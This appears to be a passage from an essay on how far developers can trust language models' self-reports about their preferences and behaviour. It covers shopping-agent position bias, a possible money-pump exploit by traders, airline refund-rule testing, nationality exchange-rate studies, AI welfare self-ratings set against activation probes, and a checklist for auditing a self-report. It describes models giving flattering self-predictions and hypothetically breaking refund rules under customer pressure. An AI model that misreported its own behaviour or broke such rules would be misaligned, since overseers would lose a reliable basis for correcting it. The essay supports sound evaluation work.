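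A real money pump would need an agent that can swap goods repeatedly, paying a fee each time, without remembering earlier swaps or hitting a spending limit. The agents in the shopping experiments bought one product and stopped.

A trader might not need a preference cycle to exploit a model, however. If being listed first is worth 14% of the price to GPT-4o mini, a trader could keep listing the product the model doesn't have first and charge a 5% fee for each swap. This would work only if the model treats an offer to swap like a choice between two new products, which nobody has tested. For now, there is better evidence for the risk that the model will overpay on ordinary purchases.

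### Skipping a test because the model answered the question

Suppose an airline has tested its customer-service model on simple refund requests, but not on customers who keep insisting. Someone asks the model whether it would break the refund rules under pressure, and it answers no. The airline might accept that answer instead of testing the model on insistent customers.

That answer is very weak evidence, since the models in *Strangers to Themselves* could barely predict their own behaviour from a description, and their predictions tended to be flattering. The airline can also test the model directly at fairly low cost. If the model breaks the rules in 2% of such conversations, 150 simulated conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If 300 conversations include none, the airline can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, at least for customers like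 the simulated ones.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* warns that safety results obtained under one framing give limited assurance under another. So if the airline later uses the same model to write social media replies, it should test the model on that task separately.

Developers can also rely on a model's self-report without realizing it. Some systems prompt a model to estimate how much a user would pay for each item, fit a utility function to the estimates and use it to decide what to buy. This works only if the model's valuations are consistent with one another. In the price study by Ford and colleagues, a model's separate prices for two items were inconsistent with its direct comparison of them by more than chance in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model.

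Breaking a question into smaller steps didn't make the model's answers more consistent. When the researchers divided a change, such as a longer flight, into 8 or 16 steps and added up the model's answers, the total was further from its direct answer than when they used two steps. They tested only four such changes, so the result may not generalize. They advise developers to repeat the audit with their own products and to compare the model's valuations with real people's, since a model could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about what the user wants.

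### Reading exchange rates as goals

Researchers can also mistake a ranking fitted to a model's choices for a settled goal. The best-known case is Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, described the paper as showing that modern models have coherent and transitive utility functions. A cross-post of the article repeats the claim that GPT-4o values Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American lives.

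Read literally, this result suggests that GPT-4o would let nearly 20 Americans die to save one Nigerian. But the experiment did not offer that choice, because its wording did not specify that one rescue would prevent the other.

This difference in wording matters a lot. In an informal rerun with the published code, each option also stated that the people in the other option would die. The ratio between Nigerian and American lives fell from about 12 to about 2, but the order stayed the same, with Nigerians above Japanese people and Japanese people above Americans.

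Mazeika defended the original wording in an online reply, explaining that the team meant the options as news about the world and that the new wording describes different outcomes. That is a fair point about what the experiment measured, but it means we can't infer from the published ratio whom the model would save. Mazeika added that the ratios move much closer to 1 when the model reasons before it answers.

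Even the fitted utilities don't imply that the model would give everything to one country. On the curves a ln N + b behind the exchange rates, where N is the number of people saved, suppose Nigeria and the United States have the same slope a, but Nigeria has a much higher b. A model has 100 doses of a drug, each of which saves one person, and wants to maximise the sum of the two utilities:

a ln(N₁) + b₁ + a ln(100 − N₁) + b₂

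The b terms are constants, so they don't affect the best division. The sum is highest when N₁ is 50, whatever the exchange rate. This assumes that the utilities of two rescues add up, which the experiment did not test. But predicting a lopsided division from the exchange rate also requires an untested assumption.

The available behavioural evidence doesn't suggest a strong goal either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, models did not write better when a preferred outcome was at stake. GPT-4o stopped ranking nationalities when Khan and colleagues let it answer "No preference".

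Ignoring the ranking altogether would be a mistake. A hospital network that uses a model to allocate drugs should test it on cases that differ only in the patients' nationality. If the model favours one nationality, the bias matters whether or not we call it a goal.

### Treating reported likes as interests

Some companies and researchers now ask whether AI systems could have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for them. A model's statement that it dislikes a task is a reason for its developer to let it refuse only if the model has a lasting preference against the task and satisfying that preference would be good for the model. Choice experiments can provide evidence about the first condition, but the second depends on unresolved questions about minds and welfare.

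According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic's 2026 welfare assessments ask models to rate their own sentiment on a numerical scale, and the company has compared self-reports with measurements of the model's internal activations. Those measurements came after the question, and the question itself may have changed the model's state. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* also cites an Anthropic system card in which a model's choices between pairs of options changed substantially depending on who asked and how.

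*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, the study in which Claude Sonnet 4 could give up coins for a theme it liked, also compared models' reports with their behaviour. The models' stated preferences often matched their choices, but their answers to a wellbeing questionnaire shifted with small changes to the prompt. The researchers were unsure whether they had measured welfare at all.

Models' self-ratings can also move in the opposite direction from internal measurements. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, the models' ratings of their happiness, interest and focus rose on average over ten turns of conversation, while the probe readings for the same states fell. Someone who relied on the ratings alone would conclude that the conversations were going well for the models and would miss this disagreement.

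Happiness was the most reliable of the four states studied. Its ratings were positively related to the probe readings taken before the question in all eight models, and the relationship was statistically clear in six. But even across the combinations of model and state where ratings and readings had a clear positive relationship, the readings explained on average only 2% of the variation in ratings.

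The researchers built the happiness probe from the difference between a model's activations when it was told to be happy and when it was told to be sad. A model can write cheerful text without anything going well for it, so the probes don't measure welfare either.

Denials need the same scrutiny, because a developer can train a model to say either that it has feelings or that it doesn't. A developer may reasonably take an easy precaution, such as letting a model decline an abusive conversation, without settling whether the model has feelings. Before a developer makes a more burdensome change, it would make sense to test whether the model's stated preference survives different wordings and personas, and whether the model will give anything up for it.

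### Why it is still worth asking

Asking a model about itself takes almost no effort, whereas Buecheler and colleagues needed 1,152 trials to measure the effect of one sentence on one model in one product category. A developer with hundreds of situations to check can't test them all that thoroughly, so self-reports could save a lot of work even if they are only a weak guide to where problems lie.

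A self-report of bad behaviour may be more useful than a denial, because models' self-reports tend to be too favourable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 20 of 100 situations. It reports misbehaviour in 6 of those 20, and wrongly reports it in 4 of the other 80. If the model reports misbehaviour in a situation, the chance that it does misbehave there is 6 in 10. If it denies misbehaviour, the chance is still 14 in 90, or about 16%, which is not much lower than the 20% rate across all situations. This example suggests testing the situations where the model reports misbehaviour first, then a random sample of the rest.

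Self-reports can also reveal what a model has learned in training. In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, models trained only on Macbeth's choices between flats could later describe much of what Macbeth valued. If a developer trains a model on sales conversations and the model then says it favours expensive products, the developer should check for that bias, even if the model is only repeating something it learned about salespeople.

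### How to check a self-report

Suppose a travel assistant says, "I choose the best-value flight wherever it appears in the list." A developer could check the claim as follows.

1. **Turn the report into a prediction.** "Reversing the list will change the chosen flight in fewer than 5% of cases" is specific enough to fail. Write it down before collecting any choices, and ask the model for its own estimate in a separate conversation.

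2. **Measure choices in both orders and several wordings.** Keep the results for each order separate, since averaging them can hide position bias. Labels need their own test. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) shuffled the letters attached to products as well as the products' positions, which made it possible to tell the two effects apart.

3. **Allow neutral answers.** Run one version where the model can call two flights equally good and another where it must choose, and give more weight to the version that matches what the deployed assistant can do.

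4. **Test close options.** Raise the price of the preferred flight until the model chooses it about half the time, then test prices just above and below that point. Also add a third flight that is worse than both and see whether the choice changes. A model that ignores price will seem to have very strong preferences for everything else, so include pairs of flights that differ only in price.

5. **Compare the report with a generic baseline.** Ask the model how often AI assistants in general would change their choice, and ask other models about themselves. If those answers predict the results just as well, the developer should rely on the measured choices and not on the report.

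6. **Repeat the test after each model update.** When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference for the bottom row of the page had become a preference for the top row.

The number of tests matters too. If reversing the list changes 10 of 200 choices, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. The developer would need more pairs of flights to tell whether the assistant's claim had passed.
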